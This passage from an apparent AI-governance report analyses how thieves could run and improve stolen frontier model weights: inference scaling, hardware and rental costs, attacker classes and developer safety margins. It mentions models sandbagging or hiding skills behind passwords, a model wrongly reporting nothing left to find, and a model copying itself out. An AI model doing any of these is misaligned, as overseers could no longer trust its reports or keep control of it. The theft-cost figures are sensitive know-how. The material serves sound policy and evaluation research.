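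Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, looked for the point at which starting over becomes a better use of tokens than continuing. They gave four commercial agents 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program for AI chips run faster, where software could score every intermediate solution. They compared the agents' progress with the gains expected from repeated independent attempts. If one person makes ten times as many independent attempts as another, the odds are ten to one that the first person gets the best result. This corresponds to a 400-point difference on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

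At first, several of the agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because they could build on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, all of them gained less, so starting over would have helped more than continuing. The slowdown came after the first few compactions, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that agents still manage their memory poorly. The strongest human contestants on the same kind of problem kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

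On one packing puzzle, they used this crossover point to choose how to split 100 million tokens. Three parallel sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points (winning about 82% of comparisons) and beat ten short sessions by 355 (about 89%). A developer who tests a model only with one long run, or only with many short ones, could therefore underestimate it.

### How much training extra inference can replace

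Some proposed limits on AI are stated in training compute, so it would be useful to know how much training a given amount of extra inference is worth. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, gave a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference.

Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, which is four extra orders of magnitude. The rule gives

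24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8,

and 10^26.8 is about 6 × 10^26 operations. Ord rounds this to 10^27, a thousand times the original training. The numbers are relevant to a pause because MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. A model just inside the treaty's limit could then perform, on a few chosen tasks, like one far outside it.

Ord chose 0.7 as a middling value, based on earlier studies in which ten times more inference was worth between half an order of magnitude and a full order of magnitude of pre-training. Over four orders of magnitude of extra inference, that range runs from 10^26 to 10^28, so the rule could be wrong by a factor of about ten in either direction. The rule also assumes that the fourth tenfold increase is worth as much as the first. Ord accepted that many methods plateau well before that, but noted that companies were quickly pushing the plateaus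 back. A revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), keeps the example and adds that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used published benchmark results to compare the effects of training and inference compute, working during a fellowship at MIRI. He grouped the results by the model's training compute and the number of tokens it used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. In every release period he examined, scores levelled off or fell once token use passed a certain point. He concluded that making up for a one order of magnitude cut in training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

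This exchange rate is almost exactly Ord's, since 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43. But it doesn't match the token counts that Ruiloba Portilla gives for it. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is a ratio of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. A gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude would need a ratio of 25, or about 2.8 million tokens for the less-trained models. By the published counts, inference substitutes for training somewhat better than he says.

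It may be even better, because he compared tokens, not operations, and a token from a larger model takes more computation to produce. A common rule is that the number of weights grows with roughly the square root of training compute. By that rule, a model trained with ten times the compute needs about 3.2 times the computation per token. The less-trained models would then have needed only about 4.5 times as much computation in total, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. Real models can have more or fewer weights than the rule predicts, and both figures come from one score on one test, so neither 1.16 nor 0.66 is very reliable as a general rate.

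Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree more about how far the exchange can go. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that anyone could push a 10^24 model to the level of a 10^27 one, because it would stop improving first. That seems likely for the science and mathematics questions in his data. But his curves join the best results from different models, so they don't show what happens to one model as its budget grows. He also left out repeated attempts with a check, which he says deserve further study, and he found that the largest useful number of tokens had generally been rising.

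Repeated attempts may be the most important omission. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites an estimate that most techniques can each save about one order of magnitude of training compute. The exception is repeated attempts at tasks whose results are easy to check, where six orders of magnitude of extra inference compute might replace three of training. That rate, half an order of magnitude of training for each order of inference, is worse than Ord's, but it holds over a much wider range.

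AISI's hacking results are a more direct test of part of this range, because they compare the same models at increasing token budgets. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is an increase of 1.3 orders of magnitude, which by Ord's rule is equivalent to using about eight times the training compute. Performance improved throughout that range and, for most models, beyond it. Ord's four orders of magnitude would mean going from 2.5 million to 25 billion tokens on a single task, and nobody has shown that a model could use that many well.

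### What $100,000 bought in cryptography

An attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK shows what one person can do with a strong model and a large budget. A signature scheme lets a computer confirm that a website or message is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices.

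A single researcher ran the project and mostly gave advice on managing the work, such as how to keep track of ideas. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the branch of mathematics behind HAWK. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, using ordinary mathematical software and published research. They reviewed the literature, ran experiments and found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but had not known whether anybody could find one.

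One copy of the model had rejected the crucial idea as unworkable. Another developed it further, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that it worked. A single run might have ended when the first copy rejected the idea.

The attack on the smallest version of HAWK cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, though they were much weaker than their designers had believed. Nobody had yet put HAWK into use. Extra attempts help when a model can check its results, and here the model could do so by running the whole attack.

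A thief with the same weights could presumably have done the same work on rented chips, and many criminal groups and any intelligence service could afford $100,000. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, though some of that fall comes from better models, which wouldn't help a thief with an old one.

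The case is weaker evidence of how much extra inference compute can add to a model's capabilities. Mythos Preview was already exceptionally capable, and Anthropic did not report what it would have found with a tenth of the budget, or what a weaker model would have found with ten times as much, so we can't tell how much the spending contributed to the discovery and how much the weights did. Anthropic's researchers also chose which successes to publish, so $100,000 may not be the typical cost of such a discovery.

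A second result from the same project shows how difficulty in checking results limits the benefit of spending more on inference. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. This also cost about $100,000, and the model generated a billion tokens. At first it made no serious attempt and responded that nothing was left to find, so a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. The improved attack is still far too slow to run, so the researchers couldn't confirm it by trying it. The model produced the attack in a week, but two people needed almost another month to satisfy themselves that it was right.

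## What a thief has and what a thief lacks

OpenAI, DeepSeek, AISI and the other organisations behind the results so far had their own engineers, chips and machines to practise on. A thief starts with only the weights, a file of several terabytes, and has to find everything else. Some thieves could do that easily, and they tend to be the ones who could steal well-guarded weights.

### Five classes of attacker

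RAND sorted attacks on AI companies into five classes by the attacker's skill and resources, with help from the experts it interviewed. It also described five security levels, each of which would probably stop attacks in the class with the same number.

| Class and security level | Kind of attack | People and time | Budget for the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
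| 2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

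The classes mark points on a continuum, so a real attacker could fall between two of them. The levels describe what a company would have to do. At Level 3, for example, staff would work with a model through interfaces that resist copying.

The top budget is plausible. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. He wrote in early 2025 that companies were improving their security too slowly to stop sophisticated states from stealing the very powerful systems he expected soon. He still thought companies could protect their most important weights if governments shared the cost.

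RAND's classes measure the ability to steal a model, not the ability to improve one. But the two go together, because security stops the weaker attackers first. If a company reaches Level 3, most of the outsiders who can still get in work for states, which are also well placed to improve what they take. Insiders are the exception, because an employee with the right access might copy the weights for almost nothing and pass them to someone who could never have broken in.

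### What three kinds of thief can supply

The table below is a rough judgement of what each kind of thief could bring to a stolen model.

| | Criminal group | Rival company | Major state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dozens of rented chips, perhaps hundreds | Its own data centres | Its own data centres, or those of its companies |
| Skilled staff | Good hackers, few AI engineers | Engineers who improve models for a living | Both, if it can recruit from its companies |
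| Specialist data | Working exploits and stolen records | Good general training data, few weapons secrets | Secret software flaws and classified research |
| Time | Months, because it needs income | Months, before the model goes out of date | Years |
| Secrecy | Has to hide from police and whoever rents it the chips | Has to hide from staff, customers and courts | Easy, if it keeps the model for its own use |

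A criminal group mainly lacks people who can train large models. It can copy a published scaffold and pay for more inference, but it would struggle to run reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It would therefore improve a stolen model most at cyberattacks, where it already has expertise and can check the results.

A rival company could improve the model more easily than other thieves could, but it would have trouble making money from it. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer can train a model to give a particular response to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a suspicious public service. If the service gives that response, the developer knows it is running the stolen model. A company that used the stolen weights only internally would avoid this test, but it would still have to trust everyone who worked with the weights.

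States vary considerably in how much computing hardware they have. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which is in Tennessee. This gap would matter if China wanted to offer a stolen model to hundreds of millions of people, but a team of government hackers could work with a tiny part of the Huawei centre's capacity.

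### What it costs to run and improve a stolen model

Most criminals don't own enough hardware to run a frontier-size model, but they could rent it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* puts the open-weight Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion weights. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, the model would fill 35 of these chips, and a thief might need 48 to leave room for the text it is working on. Those 48 chips would cost about $1.4 million to buy at $30,000 each, or about $104,000 a month to rent at an assumed $3 per chip per hour.

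Fine-tuning every weight takes much more memory, because the usual method keeps about 16 bytes per weight during training. That would require about 560 of the same chips, which would rent for about $1.2 million a month. The attacker in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss had a similar budget of at least a million dollars. Cheaper methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of extra ones, which takes little more hardware than running the model. These figures exclude wages and training data.

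Long attempts at a task are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one run of its simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens, at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, all at advertised prices. Three hundred runs would therefore cost about $25,500, $13,800 or $357. A thief's own costs could be higher, because a company spreads the cost of its chips over many customers, while a thief also pays for chips that sit idle. But a thief who has already rented chips for a month can do more runs on them at no extra charge.

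A criminal group might host the model for a month and run a few hundred long attempts for $100,000 to $150,000 in total. RAND's third class could spend several times that on the theft alone. Finding the chips need not attract much attention. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Most of the rest belonged to other companies, some of which rent it out.

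### Whether inference costs protect the weights

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord argues that stolen weights could be worth less than they appear. If companies stopped making their training runs bigger and got all further progress by using 100 times as much inference compute on each task, the weights themselves would be no more capable than before. A thief would save the cost of training a model of the old size, a cost that falls every year, but would still have to pay for the extra inference on every task.

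The extra inference also limits how much work a thief can get done. Ord cites Amodei's estimate that once a large model is trained, the chips that trained it can run millions of copies at once. If each task needs 100 times the inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A thief with far fewer chips than the developer could run very few copies. Ord applies the same reasoning to open-weight models, which he expects to become less useful and less dangerous if users have to pay for the inference compute that provides most of their ability.

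This works well against anyone who needs a lot of inference. Running a public chatbot, monitoring a whole population's messages or replacing thousands of office workers takes inference around the clock, and a thief would have to pay for all of it. Banerjee similarly thinks a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices if it sold access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

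An attacker with a few valuable targets needs very little compute compared with an AI developer. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Mythos Preview's attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost about $100,000, or 1/100,000 of that. Ord's argument would apply in full to a thief who wanted 10,000 such attacks, which would cost $1 billion, but hardly at all to a thief who wanted one.

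Ord accepts much of this. He writes that somebody could use 100,000 times the normal inference on a small number of important tasks and "suddenly operate at the level of a new tier of model". The main obstacle he saw was that gains level off, and skilled researchers have to do a lot of work to extend them. AISI's later results on hacking suggest that developers have done a good deal of that work. A thief who steals a recent model benefits from it, because much of a model's skill at using a large inference budget comes from its training.

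A thief can also benefit from inference that a company used to train the model. Ord's argument about theft assumes that companies use the extra inference when customers run the model, but he also considers its use during training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go this way. A program searched through thousands of possible moves and replies, guided by the model's quick estimates, and so played better than the model could alone. Training then taught the model to choose the stronger moves without searching, and the cycle repeated. Anyone who copied the final weights would get the results of all that searching without paying for it. The same is true of DeepSeek's R1, which learned from millions of its own attempts at problems.

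Ord's argument also gives little reassurance to a developer that has paused early. His case that stolen weights are less valuable assumes that much of a model's ability comes from inference. If so, a model that tested below the threshold on a modest inference budget could exceed it on a larger one. The cost keeps most people from doing this at scale, but a developer worried about one catastrophic attack needs protection from even a single well-funded user.

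### What time does to a stolen copy

Falling prices may ease the thief's cost problem. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study by Epoch AI of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

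The rate depends heavily on the task and on how recently a model first reached the score. The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

The 725-fold fall in price came from a different model replacing o3, so somebody who had stolen o3's weights would have missed most of it. Old weights get cheaper to run only when chips improve or software runs them more efficiently. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI performance falls six times as fast as the price of computing. If that is a ratio of rates of decline, computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Over two years, a stolen model would then become about 2.4 times cheaper to run, while the same score from the best-value model on the market would become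 169 times cheaper. The thief would be paying roughly 70 times the market price. Better software for running old weights would reduce that figure, perhaps by a lot.

*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) uses the same trend to argue that open-weight models threaten leading companies less than they seem to, since new frontier models are cheaper as well as smarter. The argument also applies to stolen models when the thief is a business, but it applies less well to a criminal, because the cheap new model runs on a company's computers, where the company can watch for abuse and close the account. A criminal would compare the stolen model with open-weight models, which are also getting cheaper to run.

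Thieves also gain from waiting, because they can use any technique published after the theft. Someone who stole a base model in early 2024, for example, could have tried DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning training a year later. This takes skilled staff, which is another reason why states gain more from waiting than criminals do.

Meanwhile, defenders use newer models to find and fix flaws in their software, so an old model has more trouble finding flaws it can still exploit. The Chinese company Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But each fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 read public fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases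 of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

So patches quickly make a collection of secret flaws useless, but do less to reduce the usefulness of a model that can find or exploit new ones. A model's usefulness for biological attacks declines even more slowly. Governments can improve vaccines, surveillance and the screening of DNA orders, but nobody can patch the human body as they would software. A stolen model that becomes good enough to help make a biological weapon is likely to stay good enough for years.

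### Real leaks, and copying through answers

The known leaks of leading models involved people who already had access. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. These are the one or two leaks that RAND counted.

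The aftermath of the LLaMA leak is a small example of headroom. Within weeks, programmers had the smaller versions running on ordinary laptops. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to fine-tune the smallest one to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and called the result Alpaca. Meta couldn't take the files back, and in July 2023 it published the next version, Llama 2, for anybody to download. Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to either leak, but neither model came close to the abilities that worry companies now.

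No company or government seems to have publicly confirmed that an outside attacker stole the weights of a closed frontier model. This is weaker evidence that no theft has happened than it sounds, because, as Brundage points out, a company might be hacked without the public finding out. A state that stole a model would also have good reason to keep quiet. Banerjee expects that getting caught with an American company's best model would harm it diplomatically.

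Officials do say that Chinese companies have copied American models on a large scale, but by another method, distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hide who is asking. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

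Anthropic had made a similar complaint in February. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the agencies that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique. The agencies accept that distillation has legitimate uses. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but they did not say that it directed them.

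Distillation gives the copier a different model with its own weights. The copier needs a decent model to start from, plus the chips and staff to train it, and the result usually falls short of the original. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes a White House memorandum stating that foreign companies can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models this way. A thief who takes the weights gets all of those capabilities at once and can use them without knowing how to train a model.

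During a pause, nobody outside a company can distil a model that the company keeps in storage, because there are no answers to collect, but they could still steal the weights. If Chinese developers rely on distillation as heavily as the agencies say, holding a new model back would block their usual way of getting its abilities and give them, or their government, a stronger reason to try theft.

### What theft adds to a free download

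The value of theft depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and most recent estimates are between four and seven months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general capability index in early 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cyberattack capability, it put GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in October 2026, six to seven months behind.

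AISI's figures are close to these. On individual hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. During 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to draw the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated how far behind they are.

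Other tests suggest longer lags. A contributor to the online discussion *how far behind are open models* points out that METR found in November 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nine months old. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, did worse on ARC-AGI-2 than a Grok model from the previous July. A developer may tune its model for popular tests, so the model may score lower on less familiar ones.

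Free models can now sometimes carry out a whole attack on a weak target. In the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done this, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through.

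The same assessment shows that a lag of a few months can hide a large difference on the hardest work. The testers gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best closed models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into the most dangerous kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 did this with none of them. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found that Kimi K3 made progress on the hardest test set but had no confirmed successes, although it was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models. Someone who wanted this kind of attack in the summer of 2026 would have gained a great deal from stealing a closed model.

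Banerjee considers why somebody might want frontier weights and finds several of the reasons weak. Selling access would probably lose money. The weights reveal the architecture but few of the methods behind it, unless the model has learned those methods from the company's internal documents. Another country might pay $100 million or more for a copy, though Banerjee doubts it would if free models are only a couple of months behind. Publishing the weights out of principle might appeal to activists but probably wouldn't appeal to a government. He also lists the possibility of a model copying itself out.

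The remaining motives are misuse and research. A thief could strip out the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development, where the comparison with open-weight models matters most. A country could also steal an unreleased model that the developer uses internally, and use it for the country's own AI research. Banerjee imagines a model that makes research five times faster, which would help a lagging country leap ahead. This motive fits a model stored during a pause well if the developer stopped before launching it. But Ord's argument limits this motive most, because research on that scale needs thousands of copies running all day, and a country short of chips would have to take chips away from its own experiments to run them.

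If a company pauses alone, the size of its lead determines how quickly free models catch up. In early 2025, Brundage thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of AI development. If the leader stops with a model six months ahead of the best free one and the others continue at the same speed, a free model will match it in six months. After that, stealing the leader's model would give a thief only a fallback.

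The lead could last longer for two reasons. Open-weight developers would have one fewer new model to distil, although they could still use those from companies that had not paused. If they progressed half as fast, the six-month lead would last a year. They might also stop publishing their strongest models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai temporarily withheld GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. A longer delay would keep a stored model ahead of the free ones until the delay ended.

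Meanwhile, the companies that hadn't paused would be training stronger closed models. Within a few months, a thief able to break into any of them would gain more by stealing from one of these competitors than from the paused company.

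## Whether a developer's tests can allow for a thief's improvements

A developer can plan for the improvements thieves will make to a stolen model. It would test its model the way a capable thief would use it, estimate how much further others could later improve it, and stop training while the model is still that far below the danger threshold. If the estimate is right, even an improved copy would stay below the threshold.

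### Stopping short by the expected gain

Let h be the number of months that a stolen copy stays useful, and let G(h) be the gain that the developer expects other people to add to its own test result in that time. With T as the capability threshold, the developer acts as soon as

measured capability ≥ T − G(h).

The developer uses G(h), a forecast of the headroom, as its safety margin. A cautious developer would choose a high estimate, because a best guess will be too low about half the time.

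Because open-weight models catch up quickly, h may be only about six months if one company pauses alone, but it could be as long as the pause if everyone pauses.

For a worked example, measure capability in orders of magnitude of training compute, as Ord's rule does, and assume the following.

- A model is dangerous once it performs like one trained with 10^27 operations, so T is 27.
- A stolen copy stays useful for 24 months.
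- New fine-tuning methods and scaffolds add half an order of magnitude a year, or 1.0 in total.
- The thief uses 100 times as much inference compute per task as the testers did, which Ord's rule makes worth 0.7 × 2, or 1.4.
- These gains add up in full, and the thief has no secret data.

Then

G(24) = 1.0 + 1.4 = 2.4, and T − G(24) = 27 − 2.4 = 24.6.

Since 10^24.6 is about 4 × 10^24, the developer would have to stop at a model with roughly 1/250 of the dangerous model's training compute. Anthropic illustrates a normal year of progress as a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold increase in efficiency, or ninefold in all. At that pace, the developer would stop about two and a half years before its models reached T.

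Suppose the testers repeat their tests with 100 times the inference compute. If the model improves as expected, its measured capability rises by 1.4 and G(24) falls by 1.4, so the developer still has to stop at the same model. The developer can train further only if the measured gain is smaller than the assumed one. That could easily happen in biology, where extra inference seems to help less than in hacking.

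### Anthropic's buffer, and why it dropped the number

Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety margin for later improvements in December 2023. Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. They therefore wanted developers to restrict models with abilities "projected to reach dangerous levels through future improvements".

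Three months earlier, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) had put a number on such a buffer. The policy counted a model as dangerous if it already had certain abilities or could gain them through further work costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". This work included fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and better prompts, using the best methods Anthropic knew of at the time. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would have been $1 million, about the budget OpenAI later assumed for its attacker in the gpt-oss study.

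Anthropic designed its tests to trigger a little below the level that worried it. It planned to repeat them whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the trigger and the level that worried it.

Most of that buffer covered the gap between tests. A model could fall just short of the trigger in one test and be almost four times further along by the next. That would leave a factor of only about 1.5 for a thief's improvements using methods invented later, and a single typical enhancement on Davidson and colleagues' list would use that up. Anthropic acknowledged that higher danger levels might need a more conservative buffer because of the pace of such improvements, and that nobody could yet determine the true upper limit of what a model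 can do.

Under the policy, Anthropic would also stop offering a released model to new customers if it proved more capable than the tests had found. If a model passed the next danger level during training, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. These steps work only on copies that the developer controls.

Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule in October 2024. It explained in its changelog that such specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because quarterly testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

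By version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in May 2025, Anthropic was asking its testers to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. Testers had to assume that somebody might steal the weights, so they worked on versions without safety training. They also had to consider what "realistic attackers" could add with scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. But the required minimum was only basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

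In a footnote, Anthropic added that it left a margin, which it called "headroom", in case someone stole the model "in the months following testing" and improved it past a threshold. This is the closest any of its policies has come to G(h), though Anthropic gave no figure and called such effects very difficult to estimate. If the testers could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it.

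The thieves most likely to succeed against a well-guarded company are states, and the "moderately resourced group" represents them poorly because a state has both custom infrastructure and confidential information. Anthropic reasoned that a model below its next higher threshold would add little to what a state could already do. That makes sense for a threshold about helping people with basic technical training make weapons, because a state has its own experts, but it makes less sense if the state improves the model and somebody then leaks the improved copy.

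Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, still addresses theft but has no fixed buffer, no schedule of tests tied to effective compute and no general standard for elicitation. Anthropic instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For models that could help design new chemical or biological weapons, or automate AI research, the argument should cover well-resourced attackers who use "stolen or modified model weights". For weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

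Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The report must cover released models and some that the company uses internally. It would not have to cover a model that Anthropic had finished training and then put into storage, although the company could include it. During a pause, someone would most need to keep updating G(h) for such a stored model.

### Other developers and the European Union

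OpenAI states no margin, but it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It often runs "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources, and less often runs more rigorous "Deep Dives". Under its framework, testers should allow for the access that attackers are likely to have, such as the ability to fine-tune a model whose weights the company plans to release. A developer could read that as permission to skip fine-tuning when it tests a model it plans to keep private, which would leave out one of the main things a thief could do.

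OpenAI acted on Astra before confirming the Critical rating, but it was reacting to results that already looked critical rather than stopping at a planned distance below the threshold. The confirmed rating describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so it covers at least some of the capability a scaffold adds.

Google DeepMind's language is closer to the formula. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, described "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" to signal when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold, before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind planned to test the model with "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" to reflect the systems people were likely to build. If progress sped up and the "safety buffer" became too small, the company could test more often or move the alert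 threshold.

Google DeepMind still uses early-warning evaluations. It says that it applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the addition but criticised the framework for relying on the company's internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

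The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what realistic attackers could get out of the model, including through fine-tuning, scaffolds and larger inference budgets. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must also include a "safety margin" for anything the tests missed and for improvements made after the assessment. The Code lets each developer decide how large this margin should be. Goemans and colleagues note that the Code also requires monitoring after release.

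A margin can be large enough for a model under its developer's control but too small for a stolen one. Google DeepMind's alert threshold had to cover only the time until the next tests, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for informal forecasts over the same period. That is reasonable for a model the developer hosts, because the developer can add safeguards if the next tests go badly. The margin for a stolen copy has to last for all of h.

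### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

A developer's tests can allow for a thief's improvements only if they find most of what the model can already do. To check whether tests can do this, researchers have hidden an ability in a model and then tried to get it back.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the skill completely, and training on one hidden skill could also restore others, even ones locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked when the testers had no examples and could only score the answers.

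In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid models' abilities with a method that was harder to undo. Clever prompts still recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. The researchers recommended that testers fine-tune models whenever possible.

This is fairly good news for developers, who have the weights and can fine-tune them as thoroughly as a thief could. But Greenblatt and colleagues warned that the method may be unreliable without good examples to train on, and these could be lacking when a model is better at a task than anyone available to demonstrate it. The researchers also knew what they had hidden, so they could tell when they had recovered all of it. A developer testing a new model doesn't know its full ability, and may stop at a score that a thief could beat.

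A model could also hide an ability without being trained to. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, among the risks it is still developing tests for.

### Testing at several budgets and projecting upward

Evidence from 2026 suggests that ordinary tests miss a lot even when no one has hidden anything, mainly because testers stop too soon. For this reason, Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, called current safety evaluations "broken" in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture (Brown, 2026). He pointed out that testers typically spend less than $100 on inference, while a state could easily spend $10 million.

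Brown wants testers to run a model at several compute budgets, plot its score against computing power, and extrapolate to the amount a serious attacker could afford. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the machine learning conference ICML, he also proposed that companies update their preparedness frameworks to allow for "realistic high-compute use".

The projection would have to extend far beyond the tested budgets. One run of AISI's simulated network attack costs roughly $85 with an Opus model, so $10 million would pay for nearly 120,000 runs. Going from $100 to $10 million takes almost 17 doublings. Suppose that in tests up to $100, a model gains two percentage points each time the budget doubles. Those tests can't show whether the trend will continue. An attacker with $10 million would score 33 points higher than the testers did if it continues, but only 10 points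 higher if it flattens after five more doublings.

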